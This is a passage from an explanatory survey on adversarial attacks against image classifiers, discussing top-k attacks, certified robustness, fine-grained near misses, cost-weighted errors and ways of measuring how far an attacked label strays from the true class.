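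These confusion patterns don't show how the new label ranked before the attack. Ganeshan and colleagues report this rank for ImageNet networks, and their results don't suggest a simple improvement from adversarial training. When the attack used the cross-entropy loss, the new label's average prior rank was 62 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 68 for an adversarially trained one. But the perturbation bound was twice as large for the adversarially trained network, so comparing the two figures isn't a fair test of the training.

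### Attacks on the whole top five

Some attacks, such as kFool, aim to remove the true class from the top k altogether. Tursynbek and colleagues argue that this matters for search engines and cloud services that show users several labels. DeepFool is poorly suited to the task because moving towards one class boundary may mean moving away from another. kFool instead combines the directions to several boundaries, giving each equal weight:

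$$\text{direction} \;\propto\; \sum_{j} \frac{w_j - w_y}{\|w_j - w_y\|_2}$$

The sum covers the classes at the top of the current ranking. On a real network, gradients again replace the weights. The algorithm ranks the classes again after each step and stops once the true class has left the top k. The paper describes the chosen boundaries as the k nearest, but the published algorithm selects classes by logit, and the classes with the highest logits don't always have the nearest boundaries, as the A and B example shows.

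Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to build universal perturbations. For VGG-16, a single pattern with an L-infinity bound of 10/255 pushes the true class out of the top three for most images.

A successful kFool attack can still end in a near miss, like attack C on the husky. This is likely for a photograph of a dog, because kFool moves the image towards the classes that already rank near the top.

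### Certificates that the true class stays

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can push the true class out of the top k. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. They report a certified top-3 accuracy of 69.2% on ImageNet when the attacker can change any five pixels, which means the true class provably stays in the top three for 69.2% of the test images.

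Their method is a form of randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier runs an ordinary classifier on many random versions of the image and ranks the classes by their share of the predictions, or votes. A simplified example shows how this can yield a proof. Suppose each random version reveals only 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels and hides the rest. Each version then has about a 9.6% chance of revealing at least one of five altered pixels. The other versions are the same as before the attack, so at most about 9.6% of the votes can change.

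Suppose the votes for the source image are 40% for husky, 25% for malamute, 15% for wolf and 10% for elkhound, with the rest spread over other classes. An attacker who could redirect 9.6% of the votes might reduce husky to 30.4% and raise malamute to 34.6%, so the first place isn't safe. But to push husky out of the top three, at least three other classes would have to match its share, and the attacker can't move nearly enough votes for that. The image receives a top-3 certificate but no top-1 certificate. (The example shows the principle, and the bound that Jia and colleagues prove is tighter.)

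The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the ordinary one inside it, and the 69.2% does not cover attacks that change every pixel slightly. The certificate also limits only the rank of the true class. A top-3 certificate for a husky allows any two other classes to outrank it. The new label could be "malamute" or, if the votes allow it, "airliner", and it could have had any rank before the attack.

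A guarantee about meaning would have to apply to groups of classes. One could smooth a classifier that predicts only the group, such as "canine" or "aircraft", and certify its top prediction. An attacker within the limit could still make the full classifier mistake one kind of dog for another, but couldn't change the certified answer from "canine" to "aircraft".

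## Fine-grained classes and whether a near miss counts as a successful attack

A small perturbation tends to move a photograph into a nearby class. Whether that class is related to the true one depends partly on how many related classes the label list contains. ImageNet has many classes related to a husky and very few related to an airliner, but a top-5 rate applies the same cut-off to both.

### What five places can hold

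When the true class ranks first, four places remain in the top five. The table shows what those places can hold, based on the collection sizes from Ozbulak and colleagues.

| Collection | Classes | Relatives of each class | Top-five places that outsiders must fill | Relatives that must rank below fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 129 | 0 | 125 |
| Snakes | 17 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Fungi | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
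| Aircraft | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A class with no relatives, such as hay | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The top-five cut-off is too strict for the husky, because most of its related classes can't fit in the top five. It is too lenient for the airliner, because even a sensible ranking must include at least one unrelated class in the top five. If an attack changes the label from airliner to that unrelated class, the error counts towards the top-5 misclassification rate just as a change from husky to malamute does.

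Lowering k to 3 would leave room for only two other classes, which could both be aircraft, but it would also exclude two more canines. Another option is to set k for each class to the size of its collection, which is 4 for the airliner and 130 for the husky. A random wrong label would then fall in the husky's top 130 far more often than in the airliner's top 4, so the two rates would need a correction for chance. The experimenter would also need a class hierarchy, which using ranks is supposed to avoid.

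### The label list changes the result

The number of classes also matters because it sets the chance level. A top-5 misclassification rate of 50% is barely above chance on CIFAR-10, but it is 12 times the chance level of 4/99 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 125 times chance on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has a version of the aircraft problem, because only four of its classes are vehicles. The top five for a truck must therefore include at least one animal, while the top five for a cat can all be animals.

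In the 2021 study, 45,089 adversarial examples made from canines received a different canine label. If all 130 canine labels were merged into the single label "canine", none of these examples would count as a success. The study's total number of successes would fall by 16%, even though the images and the network's weights would be the same.

That figure applies when the classes are merged after the network has picked its top class. Adding the probabilities of the merged classes first could remove more. If an attacked photograph of a husky gets 35% for airliner, 30% for husky and 25% for malamute, airliner has the largest probability, but the two dogs together have 55%.

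Merging classes also changes their ranks. For a photograph of a husky, a model might rank 40 canine classes first and "tabby cat" 41st. An attack that changes the label to "tabby cat" then lands far outside the top five. If the canine classes are merged into one, "tabby cat" ranks second, and the same error counts towards the top-5 misclassification rate.

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran untargeted PGD with a bound of 8/255 and counted how many wrong labels still belonged to the correct broad group. For a network with ordinary training, the share was 80.0% on CIFAR-10, which has two groups, and 36.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 20. They put the chance levels at 50% and 5%. Merging each group into one class would remove these within-group errors. The same network's errors on unattacked images stayed in the correct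 group about as often, at 84.5% and 33.7%, so the pattern isn't specific to attacks.

These results do not show that a coarser list of classes makes a network safer. Both studies counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker facing the merged classifier would look for a label outside the group, and with a little more effort could probably get some of the husky images that were classified as malamutes classified as airliners instead.

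### Birds that become other birds

Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, found some evidence that more than a little changes inside the network when an attack changes its prediction from one bird species to another. They described each class by how strongly it shows certain attributes, which are visible properties such as "blue head" or "red belly", with a number for each attribute. Their fine-grained dataset has 200 bird species and 312 attributes, and one of their coarse datasets has 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.

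They compared two classifiers that used features from the same network, a ResNet-152. The general classifier predicts the class directly. The attribute-based classifier first converts the features into predicted attributes and then picks the class whose listed attributes are nearest. The attack, an iterative version of the fast method, aimed only at the general classifier. These are the results for the smallest perturbation bound:

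| | Bird species | Kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| General classifier, source images | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| General classifier, attacked images | 31% | 70.5% |
| Attribute-based classifier, source images | 76.9% | 93.8% |
| Attribute-based classifier, loss under attack | about 20 points | about 20 points |

The general classifier lost 50 percentage points on the birds and 23 on the animals, so the fine-grained labels were much easier to change. The attribute-based classifier lost about the same on both.

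Gulshad and colleagues then measured how far the attributes had moved. For each image whose label changed, they compared two distances, using only the attributes that best distinguished the classes:

$$d_1 = \|a(x) - a(x')\|_2 \qquad d_2 = \|\phi(y) - \phi(n)\|_2$$

Here $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are the predicted attributes of the source image and the adversarial example, and $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(n)$ are the listed attributes of the true class and the new class. For the coarse animal classes, $d_1$ was smaller than $d_2$, so the predicted attributes moved only part of the distance between the two classes. For the birds, the two sets of distances overlapped. Gulshad and colleagues conclude that an image of a fine-grained class needs a larger change in its attributes before the classifier misclassifies it.

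Their explanation is that bird species have many attributes in common, so a significant number must change. This is puzzling, because two species that share most of their attributes differ in only a few, and changing those few ought to be enough. Another reading is that the bird images moved further only relative to the gap between classes. Suppose two animal classes are 10 units apart, two bird species are 4 units apart, and an attack moves the predicted attributes by 4 units in both cases. The attack then covers the whole gap between the bird species but less than half the gap between the animal classes. The raw distances in the two datasets also aren't directly comparable, since one has nearly four times as many attributes as the other.

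The accuracy figures also show that some of the errors on birds were shallow. The attribute-based classifier was still right on roughly 57% of the attacked bird images, compared with 31% for the general classifier, so on at least a quarter of the images the general classifier was wrong while the species could still be correctly identified from the bird's attributes.

Even so, the study suggests that some bird-to-bird errors are not slight. In one example, a painted bunting with a blue head and a red belly is misclassified as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes change to a white head and a white belly. Both classes fall within the same collection, birds, but the network's description of the animal has changed almost completely.

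### Close in meaning, far apart in consequences

Confusing two breeds of dog rarely hurts anyone, and people who call near misses mild usually have dogs in mind. For other fine-grained classes, it is less safe to assume that a mistake is harmless because the classes are close in meaning.

ImageNet's snake classes include the green mamba, whose bite can kill, and the green snake, which is harmless to people. Both are slender and green, so each may well rank high for photographs of the other, and both come under "snake" in WordNet. If a hiker's app labels a mamba "green snake", the hiker might go closer, whereas the opposite error would make the hiker back away for no reason. Only the first error could be fatal, although both involve the same pair of labels and the same distance in the hierarchy.

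ImageNet's seven fungus classes include hen-of-the-woods, which people eat, and gyromitra, or false morel, which can be deadly. An attack that changes "gyromitra" to "hen-of-the-woods" stays within this small group but could poison someone. A forager who relied on the label "agaric" could be poisoned without any attack, because even when that label is correct, it covers gilled mushrooms in general, from the edible field mushroom to the lethal death cap.

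Speed-limit signs often differ only in their digits, so any sensible class hierarchy would group them closely. If a car mistakes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign and drives at the higher speed, it has about seven times as much kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. Reading 30 as 40 would be less dangerous. Reading 120 as 30 on a motorway could make the car brake hard in front of faster traffic.

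Confusing two very different classes can do less harm than confusing two similar ones. If a program that sorts holiday photographs files a husky under "airliner", little harm is done. Ma and colleagues argue that mistakes between broad groups have much more severe consequences than mistakes within them, for example that it is worse for a self-driving system to mistake a pedestrian for a car than a car for a bus. That is plausible for traffic, but not for the snakes. Ma and colleagues also let users define their own groups, so someone building the hiker's app could group snakes by whether they are venomous. But those groups would not match either appearance or ancestry, so the developer could not tell from the classifier's ranking or from WordNet when an error confused a venomous snake with a harmless one.

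### The case for counting every change

Ozbulak and colleagues end their paper by asking whether a change to a very similar class should still count as an adversarial success, and suggest that the answer depends on the context. Some researchers would count it regardless, for reasons like these:

1. The perturbation is too small to change what the photograph shows.
2. The old label was correct.
3. The new label is therefore wrong, and the perturbation caused the mistake.

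*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes the first premise as the assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. The argument holds even if people are bad at naming breeds, because someone who can't tell a husky from a malamute would still give the same answer for both copies of a photograph. Mopuri and colleagues, who want to distinguish between wrong labels, accept that a robust system should avoid every such change of label.

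The argument for counting near misses is strongest when the attack is meant to find out whether a system ever fails. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attack searches for it directly. For this purpose, an image of a husky labelled "malamute" proves that the fault exists just as well as one labelled "airliner".

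The first premise is weaker for fine-grained classes than for coarse ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity perturbation of half the pixel range can turn any image plain grey, at which point no classifier can do better than chance. As the bound rises towards that level, small details probably disappear before the whole object does, so a photograph may still obviously show a dog but not the markings that separate two breeds. The common bound of 16/255 is probably too small for this to happen often, but it is more plausible at 38/255, the bound for PGD in the 2021 study. Experimenters could check by asking dog experts to name the breeds in the attacked images.

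A more basic objection is that the argument shows that every change is a failure but not how bad each one is, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to compare harms.

### Photographs with more than one correct label

The second premise is that the old label was correct, but the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that no other label was correct. That assumption fails for photographs with several valid labels, such as the one of the ox with the barn, where an attack may only switch the classifier from one correct label to another.

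The rest of the argument depends on how an adversarial example is defined. Carlini and colleagues note that in some papers the new label must be wrong, while in others it only has to be different. Under the stricter definition, changing "ox" to "barn" is a success only because the official label list leaves out the barn. Under the looser one, it is a success whatever the photograph contains, because an invisible change to the picture has altered the output.

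Some photographs cannot be labelled with confidence. A close-up of grey fur might show a husky or a malamute, and a dog with one parent of each breed is neither. In these cases nobody can say that the label given after the attack is wrong, but the model has still given two copies of the same picture different labels.

How much such instability matters depends on the probabilities behind the labels. Suppose the classifier gives the close-up 51% for husky and 49% for malamute, and an attack reverses the two figures. The label changes, but only two percentage points of probability have moved, and the prediction is almost as uncertain as before. If the attack had reversed 99% and 1%, 98 points would have moved. Both cases count equally toward the fooling rate. They also look the same in an app that shows only the top label, so a small change in the output can look like a complete reversal.

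An experimenter who wants to claim that every successful attack produces a wrong prediction can keep only the photographs for which annotators agreed on a single label. Results on the other photographs support claims about the stability of predictions but not their correctness.

### Weighting each error by its cost

If some wrong labels do more harm than others, one remedy is to weight each error by its harm. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that overall robustness is the wrong goal for most security applications because only certain errors benefit an attacker. In malware detection, for example, an attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains little from the reverse.

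Their method starts from a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{jj'}$ is the cost of an attack that changes class $j$ to class $j'$. The costs need not be symmetrical. In the simplest version, each entry is 1 if the change matters and 0 if it doesn't. An image then counts as safe if it has a certificate against every label that matters, which here means a proof that no perturbation within the bound can produce that label. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images that aren't safe, among the images whose class has at least one costly label. If the costs vary, the corresponding measure is

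$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j'} C_{y_i j'}\;\mathbb{1}\left[\text{image } i \text{ has no certificate against } j'\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of images whose class has at least one costly label. The sum adds the costs of all the labels that the proof fails to rule out. It can therefore exceed the harm of any actual attack, which leaves an image with only one label at a time.

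Zhang and Evans also trained networks to reduce these errors by adding a penalty for missing certificates, weighted by how serious each error is. They compared these networks with ones trained by an existing method that treats all errors equally, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each row of the table is a separate experiment in which only one change of label mattered, and the figures are the shares of images without a certificate against that change.

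| Change that matters | All errors treated equally | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 6 to 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Cat to plane | 9.30% | 2.60% |

Accuracy on unattacked images rose slightly in all five experiments. The error fell less when Zhang and Evans penalized more types of change. When they penalized every change that starts from an even digit, it fell only from 13.13% to 9.44%.

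The digits also show that the similarity between two classes doesn't measure the harm of confusing them. Zhang and Evans found that the network trained to treat all errors equally was most vulnerable between digits that look alike. About 10% of nines had no certificate against being classified as "4", while only 0.26% of ones had none against "9". Yet changing a 4 to a 9 on a forged cheque is a serious error. One experiment based on this example assigned each change to a larger digit a cost equal to the square of the difference, so 4 to 9 had a cost of 25 and 9 to 4 had a cost of zero. Cost-sensitive training reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while the error rate on unattacked digits rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

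Costs are hard to choose for ImageNet, which has 999,000 possible changes from one class to another and a label list that serves no particular application. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious cost matrices for meaningful security tasks either, and that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks. Assigning an error zero cost is also risky, because training then does nothing to prevent it. If the network is later used where that error matters, its low robust cost will be misleading.

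But comparing two attacks often requires much less than a full matrix. Suppose there are 100 photographs of green mambas and 100 of harmless green snakes, and the penalty is 100 for calling a mamba harmless and 1 for calling a harmless snake a mamba. The results below are invented.

| | Attack D | Attack E |
|---|---|---|
| Mambas labelled "green snake" | 10 | 30 |
| Green snakes labelled "green mamba" | 40 | 10 |
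| Fooling rate | 25% | 20% |
| Total cost | 1,040 | 3,010 |

Attack D fools the classifier more often, but attack E does nearly three times as much harm. If each snake ranked second for photographs of the other, the top-5 misclassification rate would be 100% for both attacks and wouldn't show this difference. Attack E is worse whenever missing a mamba does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. Few hikers would dispute that it does, so the conclusion hardly depends on the exact values. If a paper reported how often each class was misclassified as each other class, readers could make this calculation with their own estimates of harm.

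### Choosing the wrong label in advance

The other common response is to stop relying on untargeted attacks for ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues complained that methods that only make the correct class less likely, without specifying which wrong class should replace it, can turn one breed of sled dog into another. They considered such methods adequate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and, in their view, highly distinct. For ImageNet, they designed their least-likely-class attack instead.

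Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, made a similar choice when they tested nine published defences. They ran untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they chose a random target class for each of 1,000 images. They explain that an error between closely related classes, such as classifying a German shepherd as a Doberman, may not be meaningful.

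A random target class is sometimes similar to the correct one. For a photograph of a dog, about one random target in eight is another canine. For most other classes, a random target is nearly always unrelated, and an attack that reaches it shows that the attacker can do far more than make the model confuse two similar classes.

Whether targeted or untargeted attacks are the better test depends on whether the claim comes from an attacker or a defender. Athalye and colleagues consider targeted attacks the more meaningful test of an attack because they are strictly harder, but add that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a defence whose creators had claimed robustness only against targeted attacks, and calls such a defence weaker than one that also withstands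 untargeted attacks.

In an extreme case, an attacker could change a defended ImageNet classifier's prediction for every image, but only to the one wrong class that looks most similar, such as green snake for a mamba. An attack with random targets would succeed on about 0.1% of the images, making the defence seem almost perfect, while an untargeted attack could succeed on all of them.

Carlini and Wagner define a best case for the attacker, in which the experimenter attacks every wrong class and reports the one that was easiest to reach. To save time on ImageNet, they tried only 100 random classes per image. The easiest class is usually one ranked just below the top prediction, but a random sample of 100 includes at least one of the classes ranked second to fifth only about a third of the time. The sampled best case can therefore make a classifier look harder to attack than it is.

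Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which, mainly for technical reasons. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another, and these aren't exact opposites. Untargeted attacks are easier in principle, but running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice.

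A target close to the correct class can also be interesting. Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class, and Athalye and colleagues chose at random, but an experimenter testing the hiker's app could take photographs of green mambas and target "green snake". The success rate of this near-miss attack would matter more to the app's users than that of an attack that makes the app label mambas as airliners.

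## Measuring the distance between the two labels directly

An experimenter who wants an attack to turn "green mamba" into the most or least similar class first needs a measure of how similar the classes are. The experimenter can then use the same measure to score the label that an untargeted attack produces, without looking up that label's rank for the source image. Researchers have measured similarity with class trees, the classifier's own weights and language models, and the results don't always agree.

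### Steps up a class tree

The early ImageNet contests used a hierarchical error, which scored a mistake by the height of the lowest node in the label hierarchy that contains both the correct and the predicted label. The same measure can score adversarial attacks. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) call this height the hierarchical distance. They build on a 2020 paper by Bertinetto and colleagues, who found that large gains in accuracy brought no matching improvement in hierarchical error.

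In a simplified tree with six levels, one branch runs from "thing" through "animal", "canine", "dog" and "sled dog" to the labels "husky" and "malamute". The other runs from "thing" through "artifact", "vehicle", "aircraft" and "aeroplane" to "airliner". The labels are at height 0. Husky and malamute meet at "sled dog", so their distance is 1, while husky and airliner meet only at "thing", so their distance is 5. The intra-collection count of Ozbulak and colleagues is a yes-or-no version of this measure, since it records only whether the two labels meet below a chosen node.

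The distance depends on how finely the tree is divided. A node's height is usually the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a label. If an editor added several layers of subtypes beneath one breed of dog, the height of the node "dog" would increase, and so would the distance between every pair of labels that meets there, even though the labels themselves had not changed.

### Wu–Palmer similarity

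Wu and Palmer's measure, which dates from 1994, counts from the top of the tree instead:

$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the lowest shared node}}{\text{depth of } a + \text{depth of } b}$$

With "thing" at depth 1, the three labels in the simplified tree are at depth 6. Husky and malamute score 2 × 5 / 12, or 0.83, and husky and airliner score 2 × 1 / 12, or 0.17. If every label is at the same depth $D$, the formula reduces to $1 - h/D$, where $h$ is the hierarchical distance. The two measures then put all pairs in the same order. The orders can differ only if labels are at different depths.

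Mopuri and colleagues count a change of label as semantically serious if the similarity between the old and new labels is below 0.7. Of the image-specific attacks they tested, the least-likely-class method did the most damage by this measure, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack did the least.

Mopuri and colleagues picked 0.7 because about 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes score below it and the curve of scores bends there. A wrong label chosen at random would therefore count as serious about 95% of the time. They say the acceptable level of confusion depends on where the system will be used, but the bend in the curve is unrelated to any use. Nobody has shown that people find a change at 0.69 serious and one at 0.71 harmless. The threshold also affects how well the score separates attacks. When they lowered it for VGG-19, few changes counted as serious under any attack, and the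 attacks became hard to tell apart.

WordNet's branches vary in depth, so a fixed threshold affects them differently. Two labels at depth 18, the level of "golden retriever", score 0.72 if their closest common ancestor is five steps up. At depth 8, the same separation gives a score of 0.38, and even three steps gives a score below 0.7. Mistakes among finely divided groups such as dogs are therefore more likely to count as mild.

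Many pairs also get the same score. Suppose "husky" is at depth 16 and its closest shared ancestor with every artifact is at depth 4. All artifacts at depth 8 then score 0.33, whether they are kettles or sofas. Those at depth 12 score 0.29, so a search for the artifact least like a husky returns one from a category that WordNet happens to divide more finely. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* points out that ties are most common among distant classes, where the software's sort order for ties can determine which class ranks furthest.

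### Similarity of the classifier's weights

WordNet has no counterpart for appearance. Asking people to compare the looks of 1,000 classes would mean judging about half a million pairs, so Mopuri and colleagues take visual similarity from the network under attack. They compare the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes:

$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the three-feature classifier from earlier, the cosine is 0.99 for husky and malamute and −0.51 for husky and airliner. Real networks give less extreme values. For GoogLeNet, the lowest is about −0.25 and 95% of pairs are below 0.1, so Mopuri and colleagues use 0.1 as the threshold for a visually serious change.

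Two of their examples show the visual similarities that the measure detects. "Yurt" and "alp" score 0.137, which is enough to count as similar, probably because both sets of photographs include sky and landscape and a round tent has an outline like a mountain's. "Mixing bowl" and "eggnog" score 0.25 because of the bowls.

Measuring the distance between labels by meaning rather than by weights can reverse a comparison of networks. Of the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested, ResNet-152 had the smallest share of serious changes by Wu–Palmer similarity, which is based on meaning, and the largest by weight similarity.

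They defend using a network's own weights by noting that the similarities between classes are largely consistent across their four networks. For a typical pair of classes, the variance across the networks is about 0.0006, or a standard deviation of 0.02. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* argues that the similarities differ too much between networks to serve as a common reference. Both could be right, because most pairs of classes are unrelated and score near zero in every network, which keeps the average variance low, while the few similar pairs that matter for near misses may vary more.

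The more basic problem is that the measure is circular. Networks tend to confuse classes with similar weights, as Filus and colleagues found for ordinary errors, and those confusions then count as mild because the weights are similar. If a badly trained network had identical weights for "husky" and "airliner", their similarity would be 1, and confusing them would count as the mildest possible mistake. Weight similarity can help explain why a network made an error, but it is poor evidence that the error is excusable.

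### Similarity of the labels' names

A language model can turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for related texts. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* compares class names by taking the cosine between their embeddings. It uses BERT and TinyLLAMA, which were trained on text alone, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. The comparison doesn't need photographs or a tree, and exact ties are rare because the scores are continuous.

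The paper also argues that assigning each label to a WordNet node by hand is slow and error-prone. This problem matters for other datasets, but hardly for ImageNet, whose classes came from WordNet.

Comparing labels by name alone can give misleading distances that comparing their WordNet nodes would avoid. ImageNet's "amphibian" class is a vehicle, but the word's embedding is presumably closer to that of "tree frog" than to that of "speedboat". The embeddings of "sea lion" and "lion" could also be more similar than the animals are, because the names share a word.

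The table shows how one near and one distant wrong label for the husky score on all these measures. The embedding scores are invented, the weight scores come from the three-feature classifier, and the ranks come from the earlier example with 1,000 classes.

| Measure | Husky to malamute | Husky to airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical distance (1 to 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Wu–Palmer similarity | 0.83 | 0.17 |
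| Cosine of classifier weights | 0.99 | −0.51 |
| Cosine of name embeddings | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| In the source image's top five? | Yes (rank 2) | No (rank 640) |

The measures all agree on such clear cases, so these cases don't help in choosing between them. The change from brain coral to jackfruit in the DeepFool experiment is more informative. Mopuri and colleagues report a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.46, which makes the change serious, and a weight similarity of 0.23, which makes it mild. Jackfruit ranked second before the attack, so top-five membership agrees with weight similarity. However, the two are not independent evidence, because both come from the network that made the mistake.

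### Attacks that use the tree

Most attacks ignore the class tree, and the experimenter measures the distance only afterwards. Jeanneret and colleagues designed three attacks that use the tree to influence which wrong label appears. They tested these attacks on iNaturalist-H, which contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level tree: species, genus, family, order, class, phylum, kingdom and a common root.

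Every species is at the same depth, so the tree avoids WordNet's main defect. Two species of the same genus are at distance 1, and a plant and an animal are at distance 7. Going by the number of species in each group, a wrong species picked at random would be at an average distance of about 5.5.

All three attacks run PGD, but each replaces the usual cross-entropy loss. For the first two, the loss to raise is

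$$L_S = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

where $y$ is the true species and $S$ is the set of species that the attack takes into account. If $S$ contains every species, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

- The lower hierarchical attack includes only species within a distance $h$ of the true one, which favours mild errors.
- The greater hierarchical attack includes the true species and those at a distance of $h$ or more, which favours severe errors.
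- The node-based attack works on groups instead of species. It gives each group at height $h$ the largest logit of any species in it, and then attacks the true group's score.

The husky example shows the difference between the last two. A greater hierarchical attack that leaves out the other dogs lowers "husky" and raises "airliner", but "malamute" may still end up above both. That outcome doesn't meet the objective of a node-based attack on the canines, which has to lower whichever canine logit is largest.

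The next table shows results at an L-infinity bound of 4/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose species accuracy was 31.4% before any attack. Jeanneret and colleagues average the distance over all errors, including those the network made before the attack. Because they attacked only correctly classified images, subtracting those earlier errors gives the figures for the new ones.

| Attack | Images that became wrong | Average distance of the new errors | Distance added per image |
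|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 19.1% | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| Lower, within the genus | 16.8% | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| Greater, outside the biological class | 13.9% | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Node-based, genus | 16.3% | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| Node-based, phylum | 8.9% | 4.8 | 0.42 |

The attacks that cause more severe errors succeed less often. The node-based attack on the phylum makes the average new error 1.5 times as severe as ordinary PGD does, but it succeeds on fewer than half as many images. The last column multiplies the two figures. By that measure, the node-based attack on the genus does the most harm, because it succeeds nearly as often as PGD and avoids the mildest errors. An attacker who valued each step of distance equally would therefore aim just above the lowest level of the tree rather than at the top.

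None of the attacks fully controls the result. The greater hierarchical attack in the table raises the scores of only those species at a distance of at least 5, yet the average distance is 4.0, so many images ended up with a closer label. Even the node-based attack on the phylum averages less than the 5.5 expected by chance.

At its widest settings, which leave out only the most distant species, the lower hierarchical attack surprisingly fooled the network more often than ordinary PGD, though by a tenth of a percentage point or less. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that gradients from very distant species don't help the attack.

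Ma and colleagues set a stricter condition for success. They call an image a hierarchical adversarial example if the network classified the original correctly, the perturbation is imperceptible, and the new label belongs to a different broad group. To find such examples, they target each class outside the true group in turn until the network predicts one of them. On CIFAR-100, where each of the 20 groups has five classes, this means up to 95 targeted attacks per image.

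The results differ sharply from those of an untargeted attack on the same networks. The table shows results for 200 steps of PGD at a bound of 8/255. The second column shows the share of images whose predicted label was still in the correct group, and the third shows the share for which every targeted attack failed.

| Training | After untargeted PGD | After trying every target outside the group |
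|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with untargeted examples | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, with targets outside the group | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| TRADES | 41.3% | 28.8% |

(TRADES is a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an original image and its attacked copy.) An untargeted attack left a quarter of the ordinary network's predictions in the correct group, but an attacker who wanted to move the prediction out of the group could do so for every image tested. The untargeted errors were mild because the attack wasn't designed to push predictions further away, not because an attacker couldn't.

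The order of the defences also changes. In the second column, training with targets outside the group looks better than training with untargeted examples, but in the third it looks worse. A top-5 misclassification rate from an untargeted attack could mislead in the same way.

Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that uses one network to choose the group and separate networks to choose the class within it. They describe the improvement as significant, but with adversarial training and 200 steps, the defence raises the share in the last column only from 24.0% to 24.4%. The difference is four of the 1,000 test images on which they ran the slow targeted attack.

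Their figures for untargeted attacks aren't fully consistent either. The figure reported earlier for CIFAR-100, where 36.8% of wrong labels stayed in the correct group, comes from one table, but the accuracies in another imply about 25% for an ordinary network. Both figures are well above chance.

Trying every target takes a lot of computation, and there may be better ways to move a prediction outside its original group of labels. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (2022), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki compared 20 such methods, 19 of them new, by accuracy, speed and stability. They note that their findings could help with attacks on the top k predictions, since both tasks involve lowering the scores of several classes at once.

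### Aiming at the nearest and the furthest class

*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* also uses similarity to choose the target, which is either the most or the least similar class to the true one. Every photograph of a husky therefore has the same two possible targets, whereas the least likely class can change between photographs because of the background or other objects.

The experiment tested five attacks on three networks (EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2). The attacks were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the fast method, a momentum method that carries part of each step's direction into the next, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs for slightly altered images. The table shows how often the attacked image received exactly the target label, averaged over the three networks.

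| Attack | WordNet: nearest | WordNet: furthest | CLIP: nearest | CLIP: furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 19% | 3% | 19% | under 1% |
| SPSA | 28% | 5% | 26% | under 1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 33% | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| Momentum method | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| PGD | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The nearest class was a much easier target for the three weaker attacks. PGD reached both targets almost every time, so an experiment with only PGD would not have shown that similarity matters. These networks had no special defences, and a defended network might show a difference even under PGD.

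The fooling rate largely hides the effect of the target. With WordNet's targets, the fast method changed between 88% and 94% of the labels on each network, whether the target was near or far, but it tended to change them to labels other than the target.

The paper rates a source of similarity as good if its nearest classes are easy to reach and its furthest classes are hard to reach. Averaged over all attacks and networks, the success rates were as follows:

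| Source | Nearest class | Furthest class |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% |
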